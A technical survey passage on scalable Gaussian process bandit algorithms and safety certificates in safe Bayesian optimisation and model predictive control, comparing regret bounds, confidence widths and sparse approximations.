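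The largest experiment searched a library of 2.3 million molecules for those in the top 10 per cent by power conversion efficiency. The algorithm picked 250 batches of 500 molecules, and each draw covered a random subset of 100,000. With 2,000 inducing points, it found about as many of the top molecules as Thompson sampling with a Bayesian neural network. With 500 inducing points, it matched a neural network that always picked the molecules with the highest predictions. Each setting was run once, although a second run at that setting gave practically the same result.

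### Rewards that depend on a context

In a contextual bandit, the learner receives some information before each choice, such as a patient's age, and the reward depends on both this context and the chosen action. The kernel compares context-action pairs. The learner cannot choose the context, so it often cannot repeat an input, and the exact model of MINI-GP-UCB no longer stays small. Inducing points avoid this problem because nearby pairs can share them. *Efficient Kernel UCB for Contextual Bandits* (Zenati and colleagues, 2022) presents a scalable version of kernel UCB for this setting.

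Nyström features also help when several learners, or clients, share information. In *Communication Efficient Distributed Learning for Kernelized Contextual Bandits* (2022), the clients project their data onto a common set of inducing points. When a trigger condition is met, they exchange the matrix ΦᵀΦ and the vector Φᵀy instead of raw observations. With 200 inducing points, these summaries contain about 40,000 numbers, however many measurements they cover. The amount of communication depends on the information gain rather than the number of rounds.

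### Heavy-tailed noise

All the confidence bounds so far assume that large errors are as rare as under Gaussian noise. Network delays and share prices often violate this assumption. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* requires only that the average of |y|^p, where y is a measured value, is at most a known number v for some p between 1 and 2. With p = 2, the measured values have a bounded mean square.

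A simple remedy is to replace measurements above a threshold with zero. The threshold must rise over time to keep the resulting bias from dominating, and β must rise with it. With p = 2, the threshold grows like t^(1/4) and the regret bound like γ·T^(3/4).

A better method truncates in feature space. After rescaling the m Nyström features, the approximate mean depends on m weighted sums of the measurements. If a measurement's contribution to one sum is too large, the algorithm sets that contribution to zero but keeps the measurement's contributions to the other sums. With p = 2, the threshold no longer has to grow, and the regret bound becomes γ√T, as for BKB. For general p the bound is of order γ·T^(1/p), and for the squared-exponential kernel no algorithm can improve on T^(1/p) by more than logarithmic factors. The method needs the approximation for more than speed, because the exact model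 can have infinitely many directions to truncate.

The drawback is a very wide confidence interval. With 20 inducing points, 10,000 rounds, p = 2, v = 5, B = 2, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and BKB's ε = 1/2, the published formula gives β ≈ 168. A safe learner would need about 7,000 measurements of an input with a true value of 2 before it could certify that input against a threshold of 0. Each measurement's weight in the truncated sums also depends on inputs chosen later. This made the noise step of BKB's proof difficult, so the corresponding step here should be checked carefully before anyone bases certificates on it.

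In experiments with synthetic functions, the prices of 29 shares and readings from 41 light sensors, truncating in feature space gave lower regret than truncating the raw measurements. Nyström features did at least as well as quadrature features where both applied. The synthetic runs had 20,000 rounds and used 32 quadrature features, although the theorem requires at least 154 frequencies.

### How S-BPE lowers the regret rate

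BKB's regret bound multiplies the sum of the standard deviations over all rounds by β. The sum contributes √(γT), and β contributes another √γ through the determinant that accounts for adaptively chosen inputs. S-BPE, the batch algorithm by Vakili and colleagues, avoids this extra √γ.

S-BPE always measures the most uncertain candidate and computes its intervals from one batch at a time, so the interval theorem for fixed data applies. Its β therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. At the end of each batch, S-BPE discards every candidate whose upper bound is below another candidate's lower bound.

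After n measurements of the most uncertain candidates, no remaining candidate has a standard deviation above the order of √(γ/n). Every candidate that survives is therefore within the order of β√(γ/n) of the best one. If the next batch has √(T·n) measurements, its regret is at most of order

√(T·n) · β√(γ/n) = β√(γT),

whatever n is. For T = 10,000, batches of 100, 1,000, 3,162 and 5,623 measurements follow this pattern. The number of batches grows only like ln ln T, so the total regret is of order √(γT), up to logarithmic factors.

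For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 in two dimensions, γ grows like T^(2/7). Without constants and logarithms, the two bounds are:

| Rounds T | S-BPE, T^0.643 | BKB, T^0.786 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 373 | 1,390 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,200 | 51,800 |

The difference is larger for rougher kernels, and BKB's bound grows at least linearly in T when ν ≤ d/2. S-BPE's rate matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. Part of the gap may come from the proofs, since Whitehouse and colleagues later obtained a better rate for exact GP-UCB by changing λ. Like BKB, S-BPE takes on the order of T²γ² operations, excluding the search for the most uncertain candidate.

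The better rate has a drawback for a safe learner, which gets new intervals only when a batch ends. The intervals from one batch remain valid during the next, because f does not change. But in the schedule above, the certified set would stay the same during the last 5,623 measurements, more than half of the run.

### Comparison of the algorithms

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A is the number of candidates, and m is the number of inducing points.

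| Algorithm | Approximation | Regret | Cost | Kernels and domains | Confidence bound valid in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKB | inducing points redrawn every round | γ√T | T·max(A, T)·d_eff² | any bounded kernel, finite list | yes |
| BBKB | inducing points redrawn once per batch | γ√T | T·A·d_eff² | any bounded kernel, finite list | yes, but no new certificates within a batch |
| MINI-GP-UCB | none | γ√T | T + A·γ³ + γ⁴ | any bounded kernel, finite list, repeatable measurements | yes, the exact bound, updated after each set of repeats |
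| Ada-BKB | BKB's, with adaptive cells | comparable with exact kernel UCB | T²·d_eff² | kernels with a known limit on variation within a cell, continuous domain | yes, with V added for the rest of the cell |
| Sparse Thompson sampling | inducing points and prior features | γ√T | T²·m² plus the cost of the draws | squared-exponential and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, compact domain | only if the two accuracy conditions hold, with an added error ε |
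| Quadrature Thompson sampling | quadrature Fourier features | γ√T | T·A·2^d·d_eff² | squared-exponential kernel, low dimension | yes, with an added error from the kernel |
| Truncated Nyström UCB | inducing points redrawn every round | γ·T^(1/p) | T·(T + A)·m² | any bounded kernel, finite list, heavy-tailed noise | stated for every round, but very wide |
| S-BPE | inducing points, separate data for each batch | √(γT) | T²·γ² | any bounded kernel on a finite list, smooth enough kernels on a continuous domain | yes, but updated only when a batch ends |

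## When a safety certificate survives the approximation

SafeOpt's safety proof uses only one fact about the model, that its lower confidence bound is never above the true function. Certificates from an approximate model can therefore be valid even if its mean and standard deviation are far from the exact ones. But such a model usually needs wider intervals, so the learner may certify very little as safe.

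### The transfer argument

Let l̃ₙ(x) = μ̃ₙ(x) − βₙσ̃ₙ(x) be the approximate lower bound after n measurements, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ

f(x) ≥ l̃ₙ(x) for all candidates x and all n.

SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant tries x only if x is in the seed set or l̃ₙ(x) ≥ h. Seed inputs are safe by assumption, and in the other case f(x) ≥ l̃ₙ(x) ≥ h. So with probability 1 − δ, every input it tries is safe. The original version certifies x' from an input x that is already in the safe set, and the same reasoning gives

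f(x') ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ l̃ₙ(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

The original version also intersects each interval with all earlier ones. If f lies in every interval, it lies in their intersection, so this step needs no further assumption.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the approximation. For example, a model that ignores the data, with mean 0, standard deviation √k(x, x) and β = B, still gives a valid bound, because |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x) for every function f of norm at most B. SafeOpt would be safe with this model, but with a safety threshold of 0 it would never certify any point outside the seed set.

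The condition is still hard to meet, because the bound must hold in all rounds at once and for the data that SafeOpt itself collects. If the bound had a 95 per cent chance of holding in each round and failures were independent, a run of 100 rounds would contain at least one failure 99 per cent of the time.

### What a wider interval costs

Suppose the model's mean at an uncertified input is 0.5 above the threshold, and its standard deviation there is 0.05. With β = 5, the learner subtracts 0.25 from the mean and certifies the input. With β = 15, it subtracts 0.75, so the lower bound is 0.25 below the threshold and the input stays uncertified.

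To certify an input with this margin of 0.5, the learner needs a standard deviation of at most 0.1 if β = 5 and at most 0.033 if β = 15. If it may measure the input directly, with k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.1, it needs 10 measurements for β = 5 and 90 for β = 15. But the learner is not allowed to measure an uncertified input, so it has to rely on neighbours. Under a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, even unlimited measurements of a single neighbour at distance d leave a standard deviation of √(1 − e^(−d²)). One neighbour can therefore support a certificate up to 0.1 lengthscales away with β = 5, but only 0.033 with β = 15. Several neighbours together can support certificates further away, but a larger β still shortens every step.

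### When the certified set stops growing

With a fixed set of inducing points, the approximate variance σ̃²(x) cannot fall below the residual variance r(x). If the standard deviation of 0.05 in the example comes entirely from residual variance, a learner with β = 15 will never certify the input, however many measurements it takes.

More data can even widen the interval. If an input has residual variance r, measuring it n times raises BKB's projection term, B√(ζ/λ), to at least B√(n·r/λ). The interval at that input then extends at least B·r·√(n/λ) on either side of the mean. With B = 2, λ = 0.1 and r = 0.0025, this lower bound is 0.16 after 100 measurements and 0.5 after 1,000, which is enough to use up the whole margin. The original SafeOpt keeps its earlier, narrower intervals, so its certified set stops growing but does not shrink. The variant by Berkenkamp and colleagues recomputes all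 certificates in every round, so it could drop inputs it has already tried from its certified set.

A learner can check whether the approximation is keeping inputs just outside the certified set from being certified by comparing r(x) with σ̃²(x) there. If r(x) makes up most of the variance, another inducing point will help, but further measurements will hardly help. An inducing point requires only kernel values, so the learner can place one at an uncertified input without trying that input. The learner should still keep enough inducing points near the data, because a model that represents its measurements badly can become overconfident.

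### BKB's bound under SafeOpt's rule

BKB's variance can keep falling as data arrive, because it stays within a constant factor α of the exact variance.

BKB's confidence bound also holds when SafeOpt chooses the inputs. This is an inference from the proof's structure, because Calandriello and colleagues state the theorem only for their own algorithm. The sampling and noise steps of the proof require only that each input depends on earlier data and the learner's own random choices. The rule of picking the highest upper bound is not used until the regret proof, so a learner can replace it with SafeOpt's rule and keep the certificates with the same probability. None of the SafeOpt variants that Fiedler and colleagues review uses BKB's model, though some use particle swarms, random projections or a separate exploration phase.

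BKB can correct a bad approximation by trying the inputs that the model overrates. This ability does not carry over to safe exploration, where the first such trial may violate the safety constraint.

In a small example, the kernel is linear in two dimensions, with f(x) = 13x₁ + 15x₂, B = 20, λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0. The learner has measured (1, 0) once and (1, 1) 50 times, and for simplicity the measurements contain no noise. The learner samples inducing points with q̄ = 2, as in the published experiments, but uses the exact model's β, which is 23.8.

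- If the previous model was accurate, each measurement of (1, 1) has a leverage score of 0.02. The chance that the sampling drops all 50 is 13 per cent, whereas (1, 0) is certain to stay.
- With (1, 0) as its only inducing point, the model ignores the second coordinate. At (1, −1) it predicts 27.7 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the lower bound is 3.8 and the learner certifies the input. The true value is −2.
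- SafeOpt's rule rates (1, −1) and (1, 1) as equally worth trying. If the learner tries (1, −1), the estimated scores of both inputs are so high that both are certain to become inducing points. The next model is then exact, but the violation has already happened.

The q̄ in BKB's theorem would have kept every measurement, and its wider β would also have prevented this certificate. A safe learner cannot dismiss these constants as pessimistic and reduce them, because they make the certificate valid before the learner has tried the input.

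### What the expansion proof needs

BKB guarantees that σ̃² lies between σ²/α and ασ². A proof that the certified set keeps growing needs the upper bound, although the transfer argument uses neither bound directly. The following argument is a reconstruction from SafeOpt's definitions, with BKB's model in place of the exact one.

Suppose the certified set stays the same for n rounds. In each round s, SafeOpt measures the input xₛ with the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders. Intersected intervals never widen, so at the end no remaining interval is wider than any of those it measured. The square of the largest remaining width is therefore at most the average of the squared widths,

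(4β²/n) · Σ σ̃ₛ²(xₛ) ≤ (4αβ²/n) · Σ σₛ²(xₛ).

This step needs the upper inequality. The sum of the exact variances is at most of order γ, so about αβ²γ/ε² rounds bring every width below ε. With a fixed inducing set, each term on the left would be at least r(xₛ), so the average might never become small.

Suppose the set still excludes some x' that a learner could reach with tolerance ε, meaning that f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for some certified x. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander. Its interval is no wider than ε, so its lower bound is at least f(x) − ε. SafeOpt would then have certified x', which contradicts the assumption. Expansion therefore requires a valid upper confidence bound as well as a valid lower one.

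In this argument, the approximation multiplies the number of rounds needed by α and by the square of the ratio of the two widths. In the earlier example of 20 unrelated candidates with α = 3, the exact β is 11.2 and the β from BKB's proof is 14.0, so the learner needs about five times as many rounds. With the published β of 45.3, it needs about 49 times as many.

The lower inequality helps indirectly by keeping the sampling probabilities high enough for an accurate inducing set. Intersecting the intervals also matters more than in the exact model, because the standard deviation at an input can go from 0.58 to 1.73 times the exact value when BKB redraws its set. A learner that used only the latest interval could lose a certificate without having learned anything new.

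### Regret when the learner must stay safe

One option is to run GP-UCB or BKB inside the certified set. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, tested the exact version and found almost linear regret, because the algorithm never expanded the safe set properly. Their own algorithm, SGP-UCB, tries random inputs from the seed set for T' rounds, then picks the certified input with the highest upper bound for the reward. Its regret bound is a constant times T' plus a term of order β√(γT). The analysis treats the reward and safety functions as random draws from GPs, so it does not cover every fixed function of bounded norm.

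The first phase must be long enough to certify the best input whose safety value is at least ε above the threshold. Amani and colleagues show that a standard deviation σ of at most ε/(2β) at that input is enough. The factor of 2 arises because the mean may be βσ below the true value, and the certificate then subtracts βσ again. For a true margin of 0.5, this limit is 0.05 with β = 5 and 0.017 with β = 15.

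SGP-UCB runs an exact GP, but its proof uses Fourier features to show that the first phase reduces the standard deviation enough. A kernel error of ε₀ adds 4t³ε₀/λ to the variance bound in round t. With the settings of the paper's experiments (500 rounds, ε = 0.01, noise variance 0.01 and 100 candidates), the theorem requires ε₀ to be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The proof can assume such a small error because nobody has to compute the features. But Amani and colleagues also suggest using such approximations to reduce computation, and double precision cannot provide this accuracy.

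With these settings, the theorem also requires at least 73,000 exploratory rounds, so in the experiments the first phase ended once the safe region had not changed for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most. SGP-UCB had lower regret than two SafeOpt-type algorithms when the seed set was large, but performed poorly when it was small. The theorem explains this, since it requires the seed set to have at least as many independent inputs as the approximation has features. SafeOpt can start from a single safe input, but its guarantee covers only the inputs it can reach from there.

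### Adding a known error to the bound

Instead of adapting the inducing points, a learner can fix its model and add the model's largest possible error to the interval. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function f is within u of some function g of norm at most B, at every input. Each measurement then contains an unknown bias of at most u in addition to the noise. If w(x) is the vector of weights that the posterior mean gives to the n measurements, the biases shift the mean by at most u√n·‖w(x)‖. Since λ‖w(x)‖² is at most σ²(x), the confidence width must increase from β to

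β + u√(n/λ).

This interval covers g. The true function f can differ from g by another u, so a safety certificate for f has to subtract u once more. Bogunovic and Krause study regret, where this difference adds at most 2u per round, so they do not need this step.

The table shows how the penalty grows for u = 0.01 and λ = 0.1.

| Measurements n | Added to β | Added to the interval where σ = 0.05 |
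|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.50 |

In the example with a margin of 0.5 and β = 5, the learner loses the certificate after about 23,000 measurements if the standard deviation at that input stays at 0.05. The penalty is smaller where the learner measures often. After n measurements of one input, σ is at most √(λ/n), so u√(n/λ)·σ is at most u. The penalty is largest at inputs just outside the certified set, because the learner cannot measure them.

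This result applies to a sparse GP with fixed inducing points. The projection of f onto their subspace has norm at most B and differs from f by at most u = B√r, where r is the largest residual variance at any input. The subset-of-regressors model is the exact GP for that subspace, so even when its variance is too small, it gives a valid interval once the learner adds both corrections. With B = 2, an error of u = 0.01 requires a residual variance of at most 0.000025 at every input. The penalty, u√(n/λ), has the same form as BKB's projection term. If the residual variance is r at every input, ζ can be as large as n·r, and BKB's term becomes B√(n·r/λ), which equals u√(n/λ). Both methods therefore have the same worst-case penalty for a fixed approximation, and BKB avoids it by keeping ζ small.

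The weights give a sharper correction. The biases can shift the mean by at most u·Σ|wᵢ(x)|, which the learner can compute. If one input is measured n times, the weights add up to less than 1, so this correction stays below u for every n.

Bogunovic and Krause also propose an algorithm that does not require knowledge of u. It uses the ordinary β, measures the most uncertain inputs in phases and discards inputs that look inferior. Its intervals may be wrong and it may discard the best input, but it always keeps one nearly as good, which is enough for low regret. This does not help a safe learner, because an interval that may be wrong cannot support a safety certificate.

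### Random draws and the failure probability

Random features and sampled inducing points add another way for the guarantee to fail. If the noise bound fails with probability at most 4 per cent and the sampling fails with probability at most 1 per cent, the certificates hold with probability at least 95 per cent.

The learner draws Fourier features only once, so a bad draw affects the whole run. BKB draws a new set of inducing points in every round. If each draw independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, the probability of at least one bad draw in 1,000 rounds would be 63 per cent. BKB's theorem therefore requires q̄ to grow with ln(T/δ), which keeps the probability of a bad draw in any of the T rounds to at most δ.

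Reducing the probability of a bad draw takes little extra computation. For T = 1,000 and ε = 1/2, lowering it from 5 to 0.1 per cent raises BKB's q̄ from 813 to about 1,094. In the earlier example of random Fourier features with a kernel error of 0.1, the same change raises the number of features from about 55,000 to 67,000.

An inducing-point learner can do without this probability altogether, because it can check the set it has drawn. The noise step in BKB's proof holds for any inducing set, and the total residual variance t at the observed inputs is an upper limit on ζ. Combining these facts with the computable limit on the determinant gives the confidence width

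β = B(1 + √(t/λ)) + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + Q/λ) + t/λ).

With the DTC standard deviation, this bound holds at all inputs and in all rounds with probability 1 − δ, for adaptively chosen data and any choice of inducing points. It combines published steps and is not a theorem in any of the works cited here. If t = λ, the approximation adds B to the first part of β and 1 to the expression under the root. If t is much larger than λ, β becomes so large that the learner certifies little, which is a sign that it needs more inducing points. The certificates remain valid even when the approximation is poor, so a bad draw of inducing points slows exploration without making it less safe.

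### When the exact model has no valid guarantee

All these corrections assume that the exact guarantee was valid. Fiedler and colleagues found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a fixed number, usually 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect, they generated 100 functions of norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel and drew 10,000 noisy datasets for each. With β = 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function for 27 per cent of datasets on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

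They then ran SafeOpt on such functions, 10,000 times per function and for 20 rounds each time. The models were exact and used the correct kernel. The last column of the table gives the value of the best input found as a percentage of the maximum, with both values measured from the safety threshold. The other columns give percentages of runs.

| Algorithm | Never started | Violated safety | Violated safety, worst function | Final performance |
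|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 28.6 | 88.8 |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 88.8 |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.9 |

With the theoretical β and the correct B, SafeOpt was safe in every run, but in almost a third of the runs it could not start exploring. Doubling B raised this share to two thirds. At ε = 1/2, BKB's published β multiplies the B term by 2.4, which would raise it from 10 to 24, so a learner that used it on these functions would probably seldom start exploring. The checked β above is much less conservative if the total residual is small.

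The norm bound B is a harder problem than the approximation error. A learner can compute t from its own inputs, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an upper limit on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge. The numerical methods they review need exact function values and generally give lower limits. Underestimating the norm also has a larger effect in the approximate model, because B multiplies the projection term. If the true norm is 10 and the user enters 2.5, the exact model's β is 7.5 too small, and with t = λ the approximate model's β is 15 too small.

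The kernel's parameters raise a similar difficulty. When the model's lengthscale was four times the correct one, the same experiments again produced violations, although the paper's figures conflict. It gives a rate of 12.57 per cent over all runs but only 943 out of 10,000 for the worst function, which cannot be below the average. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, derive an interval that remains valid for a whole range of lengthscales. It uses the standard deviation for the shortest lengthscale in the range and, in one dimension, the confidence width

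√(longest/shortest) · (β + 2‖y‖/√λ).

If the lengthscale is between 0.5 and 2, λ = 0.1, β = 5, and the learner has 100 measurements of typical size 1, the width is about 136. The term with ‖y‖ normally grows like √n, as does the penalty for a misspecified model. Capone and colleagues note that a user can replace the ‖y‖ term with a smaller value if the means for different lengthscales are close. Their analysis assumes that f is a random draw from a GP and that the model is exact, so a sparse model would need an additional correction.

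A run of 20 measurements doesn't need a sparse GP, so the main risk is an invalid β or B. The approximation becomes a concern only in longer runs. If β is chosen heuristically, the exact model has no safety guarantee for an approximation to preserve. Success with β = 2 on an exact model is also weak evidence that the same value will work on a sparse one, whose standard deviation may be too small at the inputs that matter.

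### Certificates without a Gaussian process

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that takes the GP out of the safety test altogether. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x, it certifies every x' with

y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

The guarantee follows because y is at most f(x) + E, so the left side is at most f(x) − L·d(x, x'), which is at most f(x'). LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which certified input to try next. The guarantee therefore holds for every β and every sequence of models, including those with inducing points, Fourier features or badly fitted kernel parameters. Variance starvation can worsen LoSBO's exploration but not its safety.

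LoSBO also did best in the experiments, but both algorithms were given a Lipschitz constant L computed from the true function, plus 10 per cent. Outside a simulation, the user has to supply L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is more realistic than guessing an RKHS norm, but the certificates are still invalid if L is too small, as they are if B is too small.

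The noise limit E is a stronger assumption than sub-Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise violates it for any finite E. If a user sets E to three standard deviations, the noise in a single measurement exceeds E in the upward direction with probability 0.13 per cent, but the probability that this happens at least once in 1,000 measurements is 74 per cent. Each certificate also uses only one measurement, so the learner cannot average out the noise as a GP does. If y is 0.5 above the threshold, E = 0.2 and L = 1, the certificate extends 0.3 in every direction.

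LoSBO has no proof that it expands the safe set as far as possible. SafeOpt's expansion proof requires the same intervals to guide exploration and determine the safe set, but LoSBO uses them only to guide exploration. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore in some cases, though they did not encounter one. An approximate model could make such cases more likely. If its standard deviation is too small near the edge of the safe set, the learner may never measure there. Users can respond by changing β or the inducing points during the run, whereas SafeOpt would need a new proof to allow this.

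The certified set in LoSBO is a union of balls around measured inputs, so the method works without a grid. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB uses a standard local optimiser to search each ball for the highest upper confidence bound. The safety test takes one distance calculation per measurement, so in a long run the GP accounts for most of the computation. The learner can replace the full GP with a sparse one without weakening the certificates.

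A cautious learner could also require two certificates for every input, one from LoSBO and one from a GP with the checked β that does not use L. It would then stay safe if either the Lipschitz constant and noise limit are correct, or the norm bound is correct and the GP's confidence bound holds. The original SafeOpt uses B and L in the same certificate, so it needs both to be correct. Requiring two certificates makes the certified set smaller, since each input must pass both tests.

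## Approximate models in safe control

In the problems so far, a single value f(x) determined whether an action was safe. In control, safety also depends on what happens afterwards, because an input that does no harm now can lead to a state from which no later input prevents a crash. A controller therefore predicts where the system will go, using a model of the form

next state = h(z) + g(z),

where z is the current state together with the input, h is a known approximate model, and g is its unknown error. A GP learns g from the differences between the states that h predicts and the states that sensors measure. Data accumulate quickly. Lederer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Networked Online Learning for Control of Safety-Critical Resource-Constrained Systems* that controllers often run at 100 to 1,000 steps per second, so one minute of operation can produce 6,000 to 60,000 measurements.

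### From confidence intervals to safe inputs

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of inputs, applies only the first, and plans again from the resulting state. SafeMPC, which Koller and colleagues proposed in 2018, predicts a set of possible states for each future step, allowing for every g inside the model's confidence interval. The controller accepts a plan only if all these sets respect the constraints and the last one lies in a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If it later finds no acceptable plan, it finishes the previous one and then switches to the backup controller.

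Other methods use a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller can always choose an input that lowers V, it can keep the state inside a region of the form V ≤ c, which is called a control-invariant set. When g is uncertain, V must fall for every g in the interval. Suppose the state x changes at the rate u + g(x), with V = x², and the model of g at x = 1 has mean 0.3 and βσ = 0.5. Then V is certain to fall only if u is below −0.8. If an approximation halves σ, the controller also accepts u = −0.6, but V rises if the true g is 0.7.

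Both methods need an interval that contains g at all times and for every state and input a plan might reach. As with SafeOpt, any approximate model that provides such an interval keeps the safety guarantee.

### Features on a fixed frequency grid

Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, keep the SafeMPC controller but replace its exact GP with a model built from sines and cosines. Like other Fourier features, theirs come from Bochner's theorem, but the frequencies are neither random nor tuned. In one dimension, they are the multiples q/P of a base frequency, where P is a period that the user chooses. The features are the constant √a₀ and, for each q = 1, 2, … up to a limit,

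√(2a_q) cos(2πqz/P) and √(2a_q) sin(2πqz/P), with a_q = C exp(−Dq²/P²).

The weights a_q follow the spectral density of the squared-exponential kernel. C acts as the prior variance and D as the squared lengthscale, so the model has no more parameters to fit than the original kernel.

In d dimensions, q is a vector of integers. The method keeps every q in the ellipsoid

D₁q₁²/P₁² + … + D_d q_d²/P_d² ≤ ρ²,

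where ρ is the truncation radius. The weights depend only on the sum on the left, so the ellipsoid contains the frequencies with the largest weights. Since q and −q give the same waves, one of each pair is enough.

Without truncation to finitely many frequencies, the features would define a kernel whose RKHS consists of smooth periodic functions. Jagdt and colleagues assume that g belongs to this space and has norm at most B. Truncation is then an orthogonal projection that removes the high-frequency terms of g and leaves a function ĝ that the model can represent.

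### Two extra error terms

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every z and after any number n of measurements,

|g(z) − μ̃(z)| ≤ |g(z) − ĝ(z)| + β σ̃(z), where

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + Q/λ)) + (1/√λ) √(eᵀQ(Q + λI)⁻¹e).

Here Q is the approximate kernel matrix and e is the vector of differences between g and ĝ at the measured inputs. The first two terms of β have the same form as in the exact bound. The proof is simpler than BKB's because the features never change. Each measurement's features are therefore fixed before its noise occurs, so the self-normalised inequality applies directly.

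The first extra term, |g(z) − ĝ(z)|, accounts for the part of g that the features cannot represent at z. The second, at the end of β, accounts for the bias that this missing part adds to the measurements. If |g − ĝ| is at most u everywhere, the second term is at most u√(n/λ), as in Bogunovic and Krause's bound for a misspecified model, and a safety certificate needs an additional margin of u to cover the first.

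To use the theorem, a controller needs a value for u, and Jagdt and colleagues derive one for the squared-exponential kernel. They first bound the error by 2B times the square root of the sum of the discarded weights. They then replace each weight in the sum by an integral over the grid cell around its frequency, and switch to polar coordinates. The result is

u = 2B √( (C·S/√(det E)) · ∫ e^(−(t−c)²) t^(d−1) dt ), with t running from ρ − c to infinity.

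E is the diagonal matrix with entries D_j/P_j², c is half the square root of the trace of E, and S is the surface area of the unit sphere in d dimensions. A program can evaluate the integral numerically before any data arrive.

The table gives u for one dimension with lengthscale 1, prior variance 1, period 15 and B = 2. The last column gives the sharper limit B√r, where r is the residual variance of the truncated kernel. The residual variance is the same at every input because sin² + cos² = 1.

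| Frequencies kept | Features | Published u | B√r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 31 | 0.00007 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 41 | 0.00000003 | 0.000000005 |

The error falls so quickly that the looseness of the published formula hardly matters, since one or two more frequencies make up for it.

Jagdt and colleagues also compared their interval's width with an exact GP's, using 200 measurements of a one-dimensional function and 100 random seeds. With few frequencies, the interval was much wider than the exact one, mostly because of the bias term in β. The direct error |g − ĝ| was barely visible in the plot. As the number of frequencies grew, the interval's width approached the exact GP's.

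### The periodicity assumption

Every function the model can represent repeats itself after a distance P. Real dynamics seldom do, so P must exceed the width of the region in which the controller operates. If the region has width w and g is a weighted sum of squared-exponential bumps centred in it, the periodic version of g differs from g by an amount that shrinks like

exp(−(P − w)²/(2ℓ²)).

In the one-dimensional comparison, P − w is ten lengthscales and this factor is about 10⁻²², so periodicity has no practical effect. But for the control experiment, Jagdt and colleagues set P to only 1.2 times the region's width in each dimension. The factor is then 0.61 for a region five lengthscales wide, and it falls below 5 × 10⁻⁷ only for regions at least 27 lengthscales wide.

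The pendulum's angular velocity, for example, ranges from −3 to 3, so P is 7.2. The model therefore places the two ends of the range 1.2 apart instead of 6. With a lengthscale of 1.2, their kernel value is 0.61, but it should be about 0.000004. A measurement at one end then reduces the model's uncertainty at the other.

The safety theorem assumes that g has a periodic continuation of norm at most B, so it does not add this error to the interval. A non-periodic g can satisfy this assumption because its continuation can bend back in the gap between w and P. But a narrow gap forces a sharp bend, which increases the norm, so a B that is valid for the original kernel may be too small for the periodic one. A larger P avoids this but requires more features. In three dimensions, increasing P from 1.2 to 2 times the width multiplies the number of features by about 4.6.

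### Growth with dimension

The number of features is roughly the number of grid points in the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid extends 15 frequencies along each axis, it contains 31 features in one dimension, about 700 in two, 14,000 in three and 250,000 in four. A full grid would have about 920,000 in four dimensions, so the ellipsoid reduces the number of features, but it still grows exponentially with dimension. The dimension is the number of states plus the number of inputs, so a quadrotor model with 12 states and four inputs has 16 dimensions, far too many for this method unless g depends on only a few of them.

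Like other feature models, the method saves computation only if there are more measurements than features. Jagdt and colleagues also store products of the sines and cosines, which do not change when C and D do. This reduces the work of evaluating the fitting objective from the order of n·m² operations to m³.

### The pendulum experiment

The test system is a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. Its approximate model h is linear and uses a mass of 0.149 kg. The GP has three inputs (angular velocity, angle and torque), and the controller chooses plans that visit uncertain states and satisfy the constraints. The target for u was 1 per cent of the noise standard deviation in each state component, so the bias term adds at most 0.01√n to β. For 400 measurements that is 0.2, which is small compared with the norm bound B = 20.

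Computing times are averages over 100 random seeds, with the pendulum reset after every step. The exact GP took longer per step as the amount of initial data grew. The trigonometric GP's time per step hardly changed, and it was faster than the exact GP once the dataset was large. Its times varied more between runs because its number of features depends on the fitted lengthscales.

Jagdt and colleagues compared exploration by running both models from 50 seeds without resets, keeping each model fixed after training it on the initial data. They measured how much information about g the collected observations would provide to an exact reference GP, and found similar amounts for both models at every dataset size. The approximation therefore did not noticeably reduce how much the controller learned about g.

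The paper gives no count of constraint violations. It reports that the 50 plotted trajectories for 400 initial measurements stay within the limits, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 6 per cent. The guarantee allows 10 per cent, because each of the two state components may fail with probability 5 per cent.

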